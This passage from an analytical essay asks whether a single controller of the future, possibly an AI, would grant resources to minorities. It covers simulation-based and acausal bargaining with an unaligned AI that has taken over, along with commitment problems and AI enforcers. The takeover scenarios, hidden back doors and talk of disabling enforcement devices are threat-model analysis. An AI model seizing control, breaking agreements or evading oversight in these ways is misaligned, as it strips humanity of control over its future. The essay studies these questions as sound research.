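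The owners of a domain without inspections could use it to make threats. Forethought describes how someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extort resources from someone who does. The recipient of a galaxy could do the same to a compassionate controller by threatening to fill the galaxy with suffering minds. A careful controller would therefore probably refuse to hand over any territory it couldn't inspect.

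The right to leave usually protects people inside a community, but only if they know of an alternative. *Stratified Utopia* describes a scheme with firewalls that keep people in the inner layers from knowing about the outer ones, so that ordinary life doesn't seem trivial to them. It concedes that this looks unjust towards people in the inner layers, whose lives would be worse by most standards of welfare. As compensation, the scheme would move them outwards when they die, provided they would endorse this on reflection. Someone else would have to judge what the residents would endorse, and the residents could not ask to move while they were alive.

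Forethought raises the harder case of digital minds designed to enjoy servitude and never complain. These minds would not use a right to leave. Their servitude might still be wrong, but a controller that intervened would be enforcing its own answer to a disputed moral question.

### Bans on what the minority values most

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about the opposite mistake, in which a majority bans activities or goods that it doesn't particularly value but that a minority prizes. The majority would lose little from the ban, but if the minority's view was correct, the ban could rule out the most valuable futures.

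Suppose the best use of matter is in fact to create vast numbers of simple minds in constant bliss. Many people find this repellent, and an otherwise tolerant controller might forbid it as degrading. If such bliss achieves 1,000 times as much value per unit of resources as anything the controller permits, then 1% of the reachable universe without the ban is worth ten times as much to a minority that holds this view as all of it with the ban. A minority that values resources linearly, and gets most of that value from one specific use, should therefore care more about what it may do with its territory than about how much it gets.

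Epsilon-magnanimity gives this minority no protection. Bostrom and colleagues restrict the principle to values that meet little objection apart from the resources they would use. This restriction is a sensible way to find policies that almost everyone can support, and it rules out sadism. But it also excludes every harmless value that enough people find disgusting, even one that could be satisfied with the resources of a single star.

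A ban can also eliminate the value it targets. Polygamy was a defining feature of the Mormon Church for much of the nineteenth century. In 1890, under growing pressure from the US federal government, the Church's president announced that he had received a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Forethought uses the case to show that pressure to conform can change what people believe. Under a permanent controller, a correct minority view might lose its last adherents this way.

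A controller could try to ban only uses that have a victim. In the bliss example, however, critics might say the simple minds are victims, because their creators denied them a fuller life. Some minorities would also want broader bans than this, especially people who count bad things separately from good ones and so have more to gain from limits on everyone else than from extra territory.

### Taking the grant back

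By definition, nobody can resist the controller, so it can take back whatever it has given unless it has somehow bound itself in advance. A commenter on *The technology of liberalism* argued that decent treatment depends on how widely the capacity for attack is spread in a society, and linked democracy to the ease of teaching a peasant to shoot a knight. If this is right, toleration would lack the support it has had in human history once a single agency controlled the world.

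*Stratified Utopia* offers the hope that space is easier to defend than to conquer, so each group could fortify its region. This might work among rivals of similar strength. But a controller would no longer control any galaxies that a recipient could defend against it.

A grant could instead have a fixed term, with mundane values getting the first million years and exotic values everything afterwards. The post favors dividing space rather than time, because when the term ended somebody would arrive to turn the descendants of those with mundane values into something else.

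Permanent grants can also entrench moral errors. Soares, in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, asks readers to imagine that the Romans had locked in their morals 2,000 years ago. An irrevocable grant to a Roman community would have protected its slaveholders for ever. Soares thinks that whoever stabilizes the world during the arrival of advanced AI should not impose any present-day morality, including their own, and should leave the big decisions to a process that allows moral growth.

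A commenter objected that no such process is neutral. People have to choose how to combine and develop human values, and their choice will reflect the values they already have. The commenter thought this was unavoidable and acceptable. It means pluralism is itself one of the controller's values, and the controller could abandon it like any other.

Soares was somewhat comforted that, as far as he knew, all serious AI alignment researchers were trying to avoid imposing their own values on the future. This is encouraging evidence about their intentions, but they were describing what they would do with power they didn't have. A government or company might take control of what they built, and the AI might not adopt its makers' intentions.

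### The price of toleration

A controller with linear values has a serious objection to all of this. According to estimates that Bostrom and colleagues cite, the resources within reach could support about 10³⁵ human lives, or at least 10⁵⁸ digital minds. If a total utilitarian controller granted a billionth of those resources to people who wanted to make paperclips, it would give up about 10²⁶ human lives, which by its own standards would be a far greater loss than all the disasters in history combined.

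Pluralists can reply that this reasoning would also justify killing everyone and using their atoms for something better, since human bodies are an inefficient way of producing happiness. Carlsmith observes that utilitarianism, given enough power, is in theory as deadly as Clippy. A controller that rejects this conclusion already accepts that some boundaries hold even when crossing them would produce far more total value. It can't rely on the common compromise that a boundary gives way only when the stakes are high enough, because the stakes would nearly always be high enough with a whole universe to allocate.

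This reply is strong for people's bodies and homes but much weaker for distant galaxies, which belong to nobody. Carlsmith compares competition over them to a race between two countries to settle empty land, which he considers quite different from an invasion. He also imagines the law-abiding paperclip sect growing rich enough to fill almost the whole accessible universe with paperclips, while leaving everyone else ample room. He calls this a catastrophic waste, and he doesn't think that toleration makes such losses unimportant.

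A pluralist might answer that if the galaxies belong to nobody, they don't belong to the controller either. Sharing them counts as a loss only if the controller starts out owning everything, and its best claim to that would be superior force. This argument would persuade a controller that cares who is entitled to what, but not one that cares only about the total amount of happiness. Even a controller that cares about entitlement could respect every existing home and body, leave each community room to grow, and still keep nearly all of the 20 billion galaxies.

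## Reciprocity with observers elsewhere

Even a controller that cares about nobody else could have a reason to treat minorities well. After consolidation, no one within its reach can reward or punish it, but someone further away in the universe might be able to, and might care how it treats minorities. The minorities would still have no leverage of their own. They would be like prisoners of war, who can't threaten their guards but may get decent treatment because their own army holds prisoners too.

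A distant observer could matter to the controller in three ways. The controller might later meet an alien civilisation that judges its record. The controller might be living in a simulation that someone is watching. Or it might reason so much like distant civilisations that its choice is evidence about theirs, even though they never interact.

### When a payment is large enough

Let *c* be what the controller loses by making a grant, *p* the probability that an observer exists who would pay for it, and *B* the benefit of that payment. Both *c* and *B* are fractions of everything the controller could otherwise achieve by its own values. The grant is worthwhile if

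*pB* > *c*

Suppose the grant uses a billionth of the controller's resources (*c* = 10⁻⁹) and the chance that an observer would reward it is one in a thousand (*p* = 10⁻³). The reward then has to be worth more than a millionth of the controller's resources, or a thousand times the grant. An observer with as many resources as the controller could provide this. But if it only wanted to see the minority's values satisfied, it could use the same resources for them at home and achieve about a thousand times as much. It would reward the grant only to get something it couldn't produce at home, such as the survival of these particular people, or to support a general practice of mercy that might one day protect it too.

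Observers may also want incompatible things. Suppose the reward for making the grant is worth 10⁻⁵ and the controller has a 0.001 chance of receiving it. Its expected value is 10⁻⁸, ten times what the controller loses by making the grant. Now suppose there is a 0.00095 chance that a second kind of observer exists, which would give an equal reward for refusing the grant. Making the grant then raises the expected reward by only (0.001 − 0.00095) × 10⁻⁵ = 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. This is half of what the controller would lose, so it refuses.

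The result is the same if the one-in-a-thousand chance is split evenly among 20 kinds of observer who each want something different done with the same people. The controller can satisfy only one kind, for an expected reward of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. Demands that don't conflict are easier to meet, since a controller could spare the Earth for one observer and build a monument on a distant planet for another. Fanaticism is also a risk, because a controller can always imagine a less likely observer who offers a much larger reward.

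### Meeting another civilisation

The most ordinary way for reciprocity to arise is through physical contact. The controller might leave a minority alone, spend millions of years settling space, and then meet a civilisation expanding from somewhere else. That civilisation could look at how the controller has behaved and decide whether to share territory, trade or fight. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, notes that a civilisation beyond the control of more advanced ones may come within their reach later, which would give it a reason to care now what they think of it.

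Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, estimates that the nearest expanding civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if such civilisations were more common, one would already have taken the Earth. Two civilisations that far apart, both expanding at nearly the speed of light, would take about 50 million years to meet.

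A controller that had left powerless people alone for millions of years would look like a safer neighbour than one that had killed them. Even if it had spared them only to impress visitors, it would have shown that it could keep to a policy for that long. This record would matter most if the two sides were nearly equal in power and had more to lose from a war than from a treaty. The controller would gain little if it were so strong that it didn't need the visitors' approval, or if the visitors were so strong that they could take what they wanted without rewarding anyone.

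Visitors would also struggle to check the controller's past conduct. They could see little of what happened deep inside its territory or long before they arrived, and the controller could stage a thriving community in time for the meeting. The controller might do better to store detailed records of people's brains in case someone wanted to buy them. In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares doubted that trades with distant civilisations would do more for people than selling such records to local aliens. Storage takes almost no resources, so contact gives the controller a better reason to record a minority than to grant it resources.

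### Being watched from outside a simulation

Advanced civilisations may run many simulations of histories like ours. If so, a controller that seems to rule a real world could be one of many simulated controllers, and whoever runs the simulation might already be watching. The controller would lose nothing real by setting aside simulated resources for values it does not share, and whoever runs the simulation could reward it with real resources.

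Matolcsi traces the idea to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson and develops it into a detailed proposal. He imagines that humanity builds a superintelligence that shares its values, settles much of the universe, and then simulates many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, an AI with unrelated goals takes over. If this AI leaves people free on Earth for at least a billion years and changes its own code so that it can never harm them, the simulators give it 10 real planets. If it harms people, or investigates whether it is in a simulation before changing its code, it gets at most a computer to run on.

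An AI that had really taken over the Earth couldn't tell itself apart from the simulated ones. Let *q* be the probability it assigns to being in one of these simulations. By sparing the Earth, it gains ten planets with probability *q* and loses one with probability 1 − *q*. An AI that wanted as many planets as possible would therefore do better on average by sparing the Earth if 10*q* were greater than 1 − *q*, that is, if *q* were greater than 1/11, or about 9%. An AI that cared only about its own survival would be easier to persuade, because it would have little use for one more planet.

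The ten planets are only an illustration. Leaving the Earth habitable might delay the AI's expansion, and Matolcsi estimates that the AI would lose at most one hundred-millionth of the resources within its reach for each year of delay. The simulators would have to offer more than the AI would lose from the delay.

This motive weakens as the controller grows. Simulating one planet is much easier than simulating a million settled galaxies, so a controller that has settled that many can be fairly sure that it is not in a simulation. Matolcsi therefore wants the AI to make a binding commitment early, while it is still unsure whether it is in a simulation. He also admits that an AI might ignore the argument and take the planet.

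Simulators could also be historians, artists looking for drama, or agents that reward a controller for pursuing its own goals efficiently. Matolcsi thinks that probably few other kinds of simulator are as likely as a successful humanity, which has an obvious reason to be interested in this period. But the descendants of an AI that defeated humanity would have a similar reason, and he offers no way to estimate how many simulations each would run.

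One commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, said that such an AI could run its own simulations to reassure its younger self that it was safe to ignore humans. If it was very likely to win from the start, it would have far more resources for this than humanity. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer more than people would, as well as run more simulations. He argued that some people would give up many planets to save the Earth, but an AI that valued every planet equally wouldn't give up several to gain one. Matolcsi may be right, but Bushnaq also had a more basic doubt about whether the number of simulations should matter at all. He expected a sensible AI to consider only how likely humanity had been to win and how much humanity would offer.

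### Cooperation without contact

The last channel needs neither contact nor simulators. Suppose two identical copies of an AI are in separate rooms, and each must either keep a planet or give it up so that the other gets three. Whatever the other copy does, keeping the planet leaves an AI one planet better off. But the copies reason identically, so they make the same choice, and each ends up with three planets if they give and one if they keep. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by its effects, so it recommends keeping. Evidential decision theory also takes into account what the choice is evidence for, so it recommends giving.

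*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this reasoning, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality, to the universe as a whole. Modern physics suggests that we live in a very large universe or multiverse, which probably contains many civilisations we will never meet. Some of them probably reason about such problems much as we do but want different things. If one of these takes the others' values into account, that is evidence that the others do the same. A controller that made concessions to distant values could therefore expect civilisations it can never reach to do more of what it wants.

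One civilisation can repay a gift that another received. Each can help whichever values it is well placed to help, without having to check what the others have done.

A simple model shows how strong the correlation must be. Suppose every civilisation can give up a share *c* of its resources, and the gifts are divided equally among the values of all of them. Suppose also that each gift benefits the recipient's values *g* times as much as it sets back the giver's. Givers can make *g* large by choosing things that only they can provide easily, such as sparing an ecosystem that exists nowhere else. If deciding to give increases the fraction of other civilisations the controller expects to be givers by *d*, the controller expects to receive *dgc* more, which exceeds *c* only if *dg* > 1. When *d* is 1%, gifts must benefit the recipients' values more than 100 times as much as they set back the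 givers'. The number of civilisations makes no difference, because a larger universe contains more recipients as well as more givers.

The controller also has to care about what happens far away. A ruler who only wants power on his own planet gains nothing from civilisations he will never meet. Bostrom gives the example of superintelligences that each want high reward. Their goals can be described the same way, but none of them benefits when another gets its reward. In contrast, a total utilitarian cares about happy people anywhere in the universe, and an AI that maximizes paperclips cares about paperclips anywhere. Controllers like these have linear values. They might refuse to grant even a billionth of their resources if they got nothing in return, but correlated decisions give them a selfish reason to make such a grant.

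Such a controller would still need to accept evidential reasoning or something close to it. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out that agents who reason this way may do best by their own standard of expected utility without acquiring more material resources than others. A struggle for power therefore wouldn't necessarily produce such a controller. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over could well reason causally, as he believes many humans do. Habryka disagreed, citing how people respond to threats.

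Finally, the controller would have to know what distant civilisations want. Oesterheld argues that we can get at least weak evidence about this. He concludes that we should promote moral pluralism, moral reflection and ordinary cooperation, and make sure that our smarter descendants cooperate with distant civilisations too. Supporting several values is a sensible hedge when we don't know which are common elsewhere. But weak evidence about others' goals makes *g* smaller, because a gift achieves little if its recipients don't value it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of research on the idea describes it as not currently one of the group's priorities, so better evidence may come slowly.

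### Soares and Matolcsi on who would pay

Matolcsi's post replies to Soares, who had argued that decision theory gives a hostile AI no reason to spare the people it has defeated. They agree that people today can't build a simulation that would fool a superintelligence, that nobody can get half the universe by offering less than half, and that threatening an AI is a bad idea. Matolcsi proposes that people in worlds where humanity succeeded should give far more than the AI gives up in worlds where humanity failed. He and Soares disagree about whether those people exist, how much they could give and whether they would want to give it.

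Soares's first objection relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which the world splits into branches with different outcomes. A person can be 50% confident that humanity will succeed because she lacks information, even though nearly all the branches from here end the same way. If success required 75 quantum events to go the right way, each with even odds, the successful branches would make up 2⁻⁷⁵ of the total, or about 2.6 × 10⁻²³. If the inhabitants of each successful branch could reach roughly 10²² stars and gave them all away, they would provide only about a quarter of a star for each failed branch.

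Branches that split off earlier are more likely to include successful civilisations. But Soares argued that their inhabitants would have many other doomed populations to rescue and less reason to care about ours.

Greenblatt answered with an example about Soares himself. Suppose the chance of an AI takeover would be one ten-billionth higher if Soares had never existed. A single quantum event decades ago could have led to a different child, changing humanity's chances by about a ten-billionth, vastly more than 2⁻⁷⁵. Soares accepted that 75 such events would very likely be enough for a civilisation starting 50 years ago. He guessed that they wouldn't be enough now, but said he was open to argument and had meant the figure for people who could already hear the AI's factories approaching. Matolcsi and Greenblatt had the better case, since 75 well-chosen quantum events could change a great deal.

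Even so, successful civilisations may not have enough resources to compensate the AIs for sparing people. If sparing people takes one hundred-millionth of each AI's resources, and the civilisations own a tenth as much as the AIs do, they have to give up at least one ten-millionth of what they own. That minimum rises to one hundred-thousandth if they own a thousandth as much, and to 100 times everything they have if they own a ten-billionth as much. Greenblatt guessed that evolved life might control about half of all resources, and thought that avoiding the worst outcomes would take few resources even if the true figure were a thousandth. Bushnaq compared the situation to a fight over a pie that one side is almost certain to win, where a negotiated settlement leaves the other side only a sliver. Such a small share might keep humanity alive for a billion years or for only one year.

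Successful humans would also face competition from AIs in other branches. One such AI might offer to turn two of its planets into paperclips if the paperclip maximizer here turns one into staples. Soares suspected that competing with such bids would take almost everything the humans had. He also objected that they would have to guess what each hostile AI wanted, whether paperclips, giant gold obelisks or something else. Matolcsi replied that they could estimate this by simulating how such AIs come into being. As long as they fulfilled each goal about as often as it really occurred, every AI would have a reason to accept. This is a good answer if the simulations are accurate, but civilisations that split off long ago are harder to simulate accurately.

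The last question was whether the survivors would keep their word. Matolcsi wants to promise now to give up resources later, because he expects to lose interest once his friends and family are safe. Wei Dai, an early theorist of decisions of this kind, saw no way for people today to bind their future selves. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult might well keep a vow to spend one hundred-millionth of it on action figures. Dai answered that money has sharply diminishing returns for people today but won't for future utilitarians, so giving up a hundred-millionth would feel like a much larger sacrifice to them.

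However, the payers don't all have to agree. A small group that still had a common-sense concern for saving lives could pay out of its own property, if it had any. If a controller had taken over the successful world too, the payments would depend on that controller's values.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom draws on all three channels in a broader argument, presented as the outline of a draft. He first claims that there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. He gives several independent reasons to expect one, including the possibilities that we are simulated, that the universe is infinite, and that there are many universes.

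This first premise is the best supported, at least if it means only that powerful civilisations exist somewhere. They needn't form a group, since Bostrom accepts that members of the host could be at war or have nothing to do with one another.

His next premises are that some regions lie outside the host's direct control, that the host may care about them anyway, and that it can influence them indirectly. For example, the host might predict how people in such a region would behave, then let its prediction affect how it treats something they care about in a region it controls. But advanced civilisations may not want any influence. They might refuse on principle to interfere with others, or hide for fear of starting a war. According to the aestivation hypothesis, they might lie almost dormant for billions of years, until the universe is cold enough to compute more efficiently.

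Bostrom suggests that there may be cosmic norms, much as there are norms in clubs and between countries. Civilisations might converge on the same values as they mature, or they might coordinate by predicting one another's choices. But if two civilisations are millions of light years apart, each could wait millions of years to learn whether the other had kept an agreement. Civilisations of very unequal power might not need norms. If one imposes a rule on another, the weaker one has a prudential reason to obey but much less of a moral one.

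If there are norms, Bostrom thinks we have both kinds of reason to respect them. He compares our position to that of someone sharing a sleeping compartment on a train with several people who want the window open. Even if that person is strong enough to keep it shut, they may have a moral reason to give way. He concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a good cosmic citizen, one that cooperates broadly, respects the preferences of the host and perhaps uses only part of its resources for its own purposes.

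A critic of the argument holds that each of its five assumptions depends on the earlier ones. Advanced minds have to be rational in roughly our sense, be able to coordinate over vast distances, and have stable preferences about the cosmos. Those preferences have to give others a reason to comply, and a superintelligence has to be able to discover them. If each assumption had a one-in-four chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be about one in a thousand. This happens to equal *p* in the first example, but it is only the chance that discoverable norms exist. The chance that those norms also require a grant to a powerless minority is smaller.

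### Whose values gain

In the train example, a considerate traveller lets the other passengers open the window, but that doesn't settle how he should treat a mouse in his luggage. Similarly, a controller could be an excellent cosmic citizen and ignore everyone at home. Bostrom lists several ways to count votes on cosmic norms, including one per person, one per civilisation and one per joule of free energy, and he warns against insisting on whichever seems fairest to us. Requiring observers to give something in return favours the powerful, since it excludes any observer with nothing to offer.

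A local minority, whatever its size, could gain if powerful observers elsewhere share its values. The grant would depend on how common those values are among distant civilisations, so values held by one philosopher on Earth could receive a large grant while values held by eight billion people receive nothing. The correct view might benefit even if nobody here holds it, which neither benevolence nor equal shares for existing people can achieve. But the controller would have no reason to give the resources to the local holders, because it could satisfy those values itself, perhaps without their knowledge.

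Resources here must also be able to serve the observers' values. If those values are satiable and the observers already have all they want at home, they will offer nothing in return for resources here, except perhaps for the safety of particular people or places. If their values are linear, they want resources everywhere, but neither side gains from an even exchange when both are equally good at producing what each wants. The controller and the observers both gain only if the observers want things that are easier to provide here than where they are.

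A minority whose values are unpopular elsewhere has to hope that observers there reward kindness to the weak. Every powerful civilisation was once weak and might have lost everything to an agency that controlled its world. Before it knew the outcome, it might gladly have joined a scheme in which winners use some of their resources to show mercy to losers. Once it has won, it knows it will never need that mercy. Bostrom similarly observes that some prudential reasons to follow norms depend on uncertainties that a better-informed civilisation may no longer have.

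Such observers would also trade for only a limited set of things. Matolcsi would reward an AI for letting people live freely on Earth and raise their children, and would reward it less if it kept only some of them alive. He describes this as a bad deal for a total utilitarian, since he gives up several planets in one world to save one in another. His scheme would satisfy the many people who want roughly what he wants, but a minority with linear values would keep their lives and homes and get hardly anything towards their goals.

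Observers can also make things worse. Some might find a minority's values repulsive and reward the controller for suppressing them, and others might make threats. This is why another commenter advised Matolcsi not to commit strongly to trading with distant agents until people understood such trades better. An indifferent controller that starts to care what observers want may become kinder or crueller, depending on which observers it thinks are most likely.

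### Whether correct values are common elsewhere

If there are moral truths, and advanced minds tend to discover them and act on them, the correct values would be common among observers. Bostrom doubts that our species, with its troubled history, would be better at finding moral truths than the average member of a group that surpasses us in almost every other kind of knowledge. Most observers elsewhere might then support a minority on Earth that held the correct values. But whatever leads distant civilisations to the truth would probably lead the controller there too, and then the minority wouldn't need their help. The minority would need help if something had gone wrong on Earth, such as a dictator refusing to think about ethics while still being willing to trade.

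However, correct values may not be what made powerful civilisations powerful. Suppose a tenth of all civilisations act on correct values, but each of them ends up with only a tenth of the resources that each other civilisation has, because it leaves more of space to its neighbours. Together they then hold 0.01/(0.01 + 0.9), or about 1.1%, of all resources. Much of the host could also consist of AIs whose makers lost control of them. Bostrom considers the possibility that such accidents nearly always produce AIs with the same goal, in which case the host might prefer that we fail to control our AI too.

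If there are no moral truths, the values a person would reach after ideal reflection may depend on her biology, her upbringing and the order in which she considered the arguments. An infinite universe would contain others who agree with her, but the controller would care about the share of power they hold among all observers, which could be far below one in a billion. She would have to rely on observers who do not share her values but reward mercy, and they would be more likely to reward the controller for letting her survive than for running a galaxy according to her values.

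## Commitments made before consolidation

Before one agency controls the world, several contenders may compete for that position, none of them sure of winning. Each might promise the others a share of resources if it won, in return for the same promise. If the winner kept its promise, the losers would receive resources even if the winner had no doubts about its own values and no sympathy for theirs.

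A grant agreed before consolidation could be large, because the recipients would still have leverage when they negotiated it, but the controller would have to deliver it after they had lost that leverage.

### Why contenders would agree to share

Suppose A has a 90% chance of winning control, B has a 10% chance, and fighting would destroy 5% of all resources. Both have square-root utility, so four times the resources are worth twice as much to them. If they fight, the winner gets 0.95 of the original total and the loser gets nothing. A's expected utility is then 0.9 × √0.95, or 0.877, and B's is 0.1 × √0.95, or 0.097. Both do better if they agree to split everything 90/10 without fighting, because A's utility is then √0.9, or 0.949, and B's is √0.1, or 0.316.

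| Outcome | A, square-root | B, square-root | A, linear | B, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They fight | 0.877 | 0.097 | 0.855 | 0.095 |
| They split 90/10 | 0.949 | 0.316 | 0.900 | 0.100 |
| They agree to split, but A takes everything | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Other splits would also be better for both than fighting. The contest is worth as much to A as a guaranteed 77% of the resources, and as much to B as a guaranteed 1%. They could therefore settle on any share for B between about 1% and 23%.

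Most of this gain comes from avoiding risk. If both contenders have linear values, the only gain is the 5% that fighting would destroy, and both benefit only if B's share is between 9.5% and 14.5%. If fighting destroyed nothing, no split could leave both of these contenders better off. A contender with satiable values could accept far less than 1%, provided it was certain to get it.

Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) applies this reasoning to the United States and China. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work at least as well as people. In the paper's example, the country that wins the race to AGI ends up with 10,000 units of resources and the other with 1, and both have logarithmic utility. At even odds, each country values the race as much as a guaranteed 100 units, so it would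 prefer any deal that guarantees it more than that. An equal split would give each country about 5,000 units, 50 times that threshold.

The paper defines the surplus as what remains of the 10,000 units after each side receives what the race is worth to it. The surplus is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and 9% when that chance is 99%.

Waiting therefore tends to shrink the gains from a deal. Suppose the odds are even today, and tomorrow's news will give one country or the other a 90% chance. The surplus then falls from 98% to 60%, whichever country is ahead. The weaker side has more reason to hurry, but it can offer the leader a larger share for signing now.

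The calculation assumes that both sides agree on the odds. If A in the first example believed it had a 95% chance of winning and B believed its own chance was 40%, A would demand at least 86% of the resources and B at least 15%, so no split could satisfy both. Overconfident rivals may therefore fight even if each would honour an agreement.

It also assumes that the two governments are risk-averse, which seems reasonable if they mainly want their citizens to be safe and prosperous. But if the winner's values became linear as it grew richer, it would have signed the agreement when an extra galaxy was worth little to it, and would have to hand over galaxies when each one was worth as much to it as the last.

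### Why the winner would break its promise

Once A has consolidated control, it can take B's tenth and raise its own utility from 0.949 to 1. B can foresee this and may refuse the deal, although both would gain if A kept it. Economists call this a commitment problem.

How much trust B needs depends on its values. Suppose B gets nothing if A breaks the agreement. With square-root utility, B should sign if it thinks A is more than 31% likely to keep its word, since a 31% chance of 0.316 utility is about what B expects from fighting. With linear utility, B needs to be more than 95% confident. Contenders who care mainly about avoiding ruin might therefore accept a promise even if they think the winner will probably break it.

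Businesses use contracts and courts to hold each other to their promises. The Coase theorem says that parties who can bargain freely and enforce their contracts will reach an efficient outcome, whoever starts with the legal rights. *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu, 2003) explains why this often fails in politics. The state enforces contracts, so nobody can enforce a contract against whoever controls the state. Citizens can't hold a ruler to a promise of restraint, and a ruler who steps down in return for a pension can't make the next government pay it.

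Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas (2014), in *The Political Coase Theorem*, tested in a laboratory how much commitment matters. Better opportunities to commit increased players' total earnings, but only large improvements had a significant effect. Where commitment was weak, players cooperated more than the model predicted, which suggests that some people keep agreements without being forced to. Still, a slightly stronger treaty might do little to reassure a contender who was about to disarm.

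England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688 is the standard example of a government that managed to bind itself. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) argues that England's new institutions let the government commit credibly to upholding property rights. The Crown depended on Parliament for taxes, and Parliament had just shown that it could replace a king. Lenders responded by lending more, and the government's debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to almost £17 million in 1697.

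Those lenders had friends in Parliament and could refuse to lend again. Irish Catholics had much less protection. Their army surrendered in 1691 under the Treaty of Limerick, which promised them a degree of religious toleration, but within a few years the Protestant parliament in Dublin was passing laws against Catholics. The same settlement made the government reliable only towards people who still had leverage, which the Catholics had given up by surrendering.

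A world republic could copy the English remedy by dividing power among a legislature, courts and regions, but this would protect only the groups that could block decisions.

### Retaliation and machine enforcement

One way to keep the agreement is to prevent anyone from consolidating. Under the arrangement Forethought calls iterative growth, two powers expand in proportion and each punishes small violations by the other. Cold War treaties worked partly like this, since satellites and inspections made cheating on nuclear limits visible, and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty restricted defences so that each side remained vulnerable to the other. The balance holds if both sides can observe each other, care enough about the future, and can't win with a single move. A secret breakthrough in AI could make such a move possible before anyone noticed.

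Contenders could also build machines that punish a violation automatically. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand" system was meant to launch nuclear missiles even after an attack had killed the country's leaders. AI systems could respond in proportion to smaller violations, or damage their own side's assets if that side broke the agreement. Even an unreliable device might be enough to deter a violation. In the 90/10 example, suppose the device destroys everything A has with probability *q* if A seizes B's share. A is better off keeping the deal if *q* is above about 5% with square-root utility, or above 10% with linear utility.

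But A would have a very long time to disable the device. B would also have to check that the device did what A claimed, and inspecting a rival's military AI might reveal secrets or miss a hidden override.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman describe a stronger solution in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023). Groups that disagree could jointly design AI systems to carry out a compromise, then give those systems enough military power to enforce it. Besides writing the agreement down, the founders could discuss thousands of difficult cases with an AI and preserve its understanding of what they meant. When a new question arose, the institution could start fresh copies of the original AI and ask them to decide.

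Several copies can correct one another's random errors. If five independently prepared copies each have a 1% chance of misreading a clause, a majority will misread it only about once in 100,000 times. Comparing copies would not remove a flaw they all share. Finnveden and his co-authors think it more likely than not that such an institution could practically eliminate internal sources of value drift. They are less certain of this than of its ability to preserve information or defeat challengers, and they note that nobody yet knows how to give advanced AI the intended goals.

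An enforcer strong enough to hold A to the agreement would itself be the controller. B would then have to rely on the enforcer wanting to carry out the deal, since nobody could force it to. Whether it wants to depends on what the contenders build into it beforehand, and each has a reason to hide a back door in it. Forethought's paper on early deals suggests that joint design might make an AI enforcer's motives tamper-proof and easy to verify, but its conclusion on whether such a deal would be possible is fairly uncertain, though more hopeful than not.

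Better commitment technology also makes threats more feasible, as Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* notes. A contender that can bind itself to hand over a tenth of the universe can also bind itself to cause a disaster unless it gets more.

### A successor with merged goals

The contenders could skip the separate enforcer and build a single successor that pursues all their goals. A commenter on *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes that the United States and China jointly build a "consensus" superintelligence aligned to "the good". The contenders might find it easier to combine the goals they already have than to agree on what is good.

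The choice of formula matters as much here as it does under moral uncertainty. If both sides have linear values, a weighted sum gives everything to A, while the logarithmic formula from the bargaining rule gives 90% of the resources to A and 10% to B. So B's negotiators would need to secure the right formula as well as the right weights.

Differences in belief add a problem that Andrew Critch identified in *Toward Negotiable Reinforcement Learning* (2017). He considered two parties who build an AI together and want a policy with no alternative that both would prefer. If their predictions differ, the AI can't give each party's values a constant weight, but has to multiply that weight by the probability the party gave to what the AI later observes.

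For example, suppose A and B start with equal weights. A gives an event an 80% probability, B gives it 40%, and it happens. A's weight becomes twice B's. After ten such events, A's weight is 1,024 (2¹⁰) times B's. With the logarithmic formula, B's share falls from half to about 0.1% over those ten events. With linear values and a plain weighted sum, B's share falls to zero after the first event.

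Neither party has cheated. In effect, they made a long series of bets, with each accepting less influence in futures it considered unlikely in return for more in futures it considered likely. But good values don't guarantee good forecasts, so a party with correct values could lose almost all its influence this way. It could insist on a fixed share instead, but both sides would then turn down a policy that each expected to be better for itself.

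Contenders can also bet on which ethical view is correct. In an example from Forethought, Ava and Ben each own 50 units of resources. Both think there is a 10% chance that total utilitarianism, or something close to it, will turn out to be correct, in which case Ava thinks each unit would do 100 times as much good. They agree that Ben will give Ava all 50 of his units if it does, and that Ava will give Ben 6 of hers otherwise. The bet raises Ava's expected result, by her own measure, from 545 to about 1,040, and Ben's expected resources from 50 to 50.4. An AI they both trust would decide who had won.

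If the arbiter judged correctly, such bets would move resources towards people with correct values. But Ava can gain only as much as others will stake, and she needs resources of her own to bet. A controller that disliked the verdict could also refuse to recognize the bet.

### Transfers made in advance

The losers wouldn't have to trust the winner if they received their benefits before the contest ended. B could sell its claim on the future for money and spend it at once. This might suit someone who wants a comfortable life, but someone who wants distant galaxies can't get them yet. If B saves the money or buys land with it, the controller can later take back the money or land, like any other grant.

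Early sales can also go badly for the seller. In the 1990s, the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Many were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers quickly for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich. Forethought's paper on early deals suggests limiting how much anyone can stake, perhaps to 10% of their eventual claim.

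Contenders could instead give others some control over the technology. In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), MacAskill models a proposed project on Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founding members 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that agreed to stop training frontier models, and outside investors could buy the remaining 23%. The United States could make most decisions alone, but major ones, such as what goals to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

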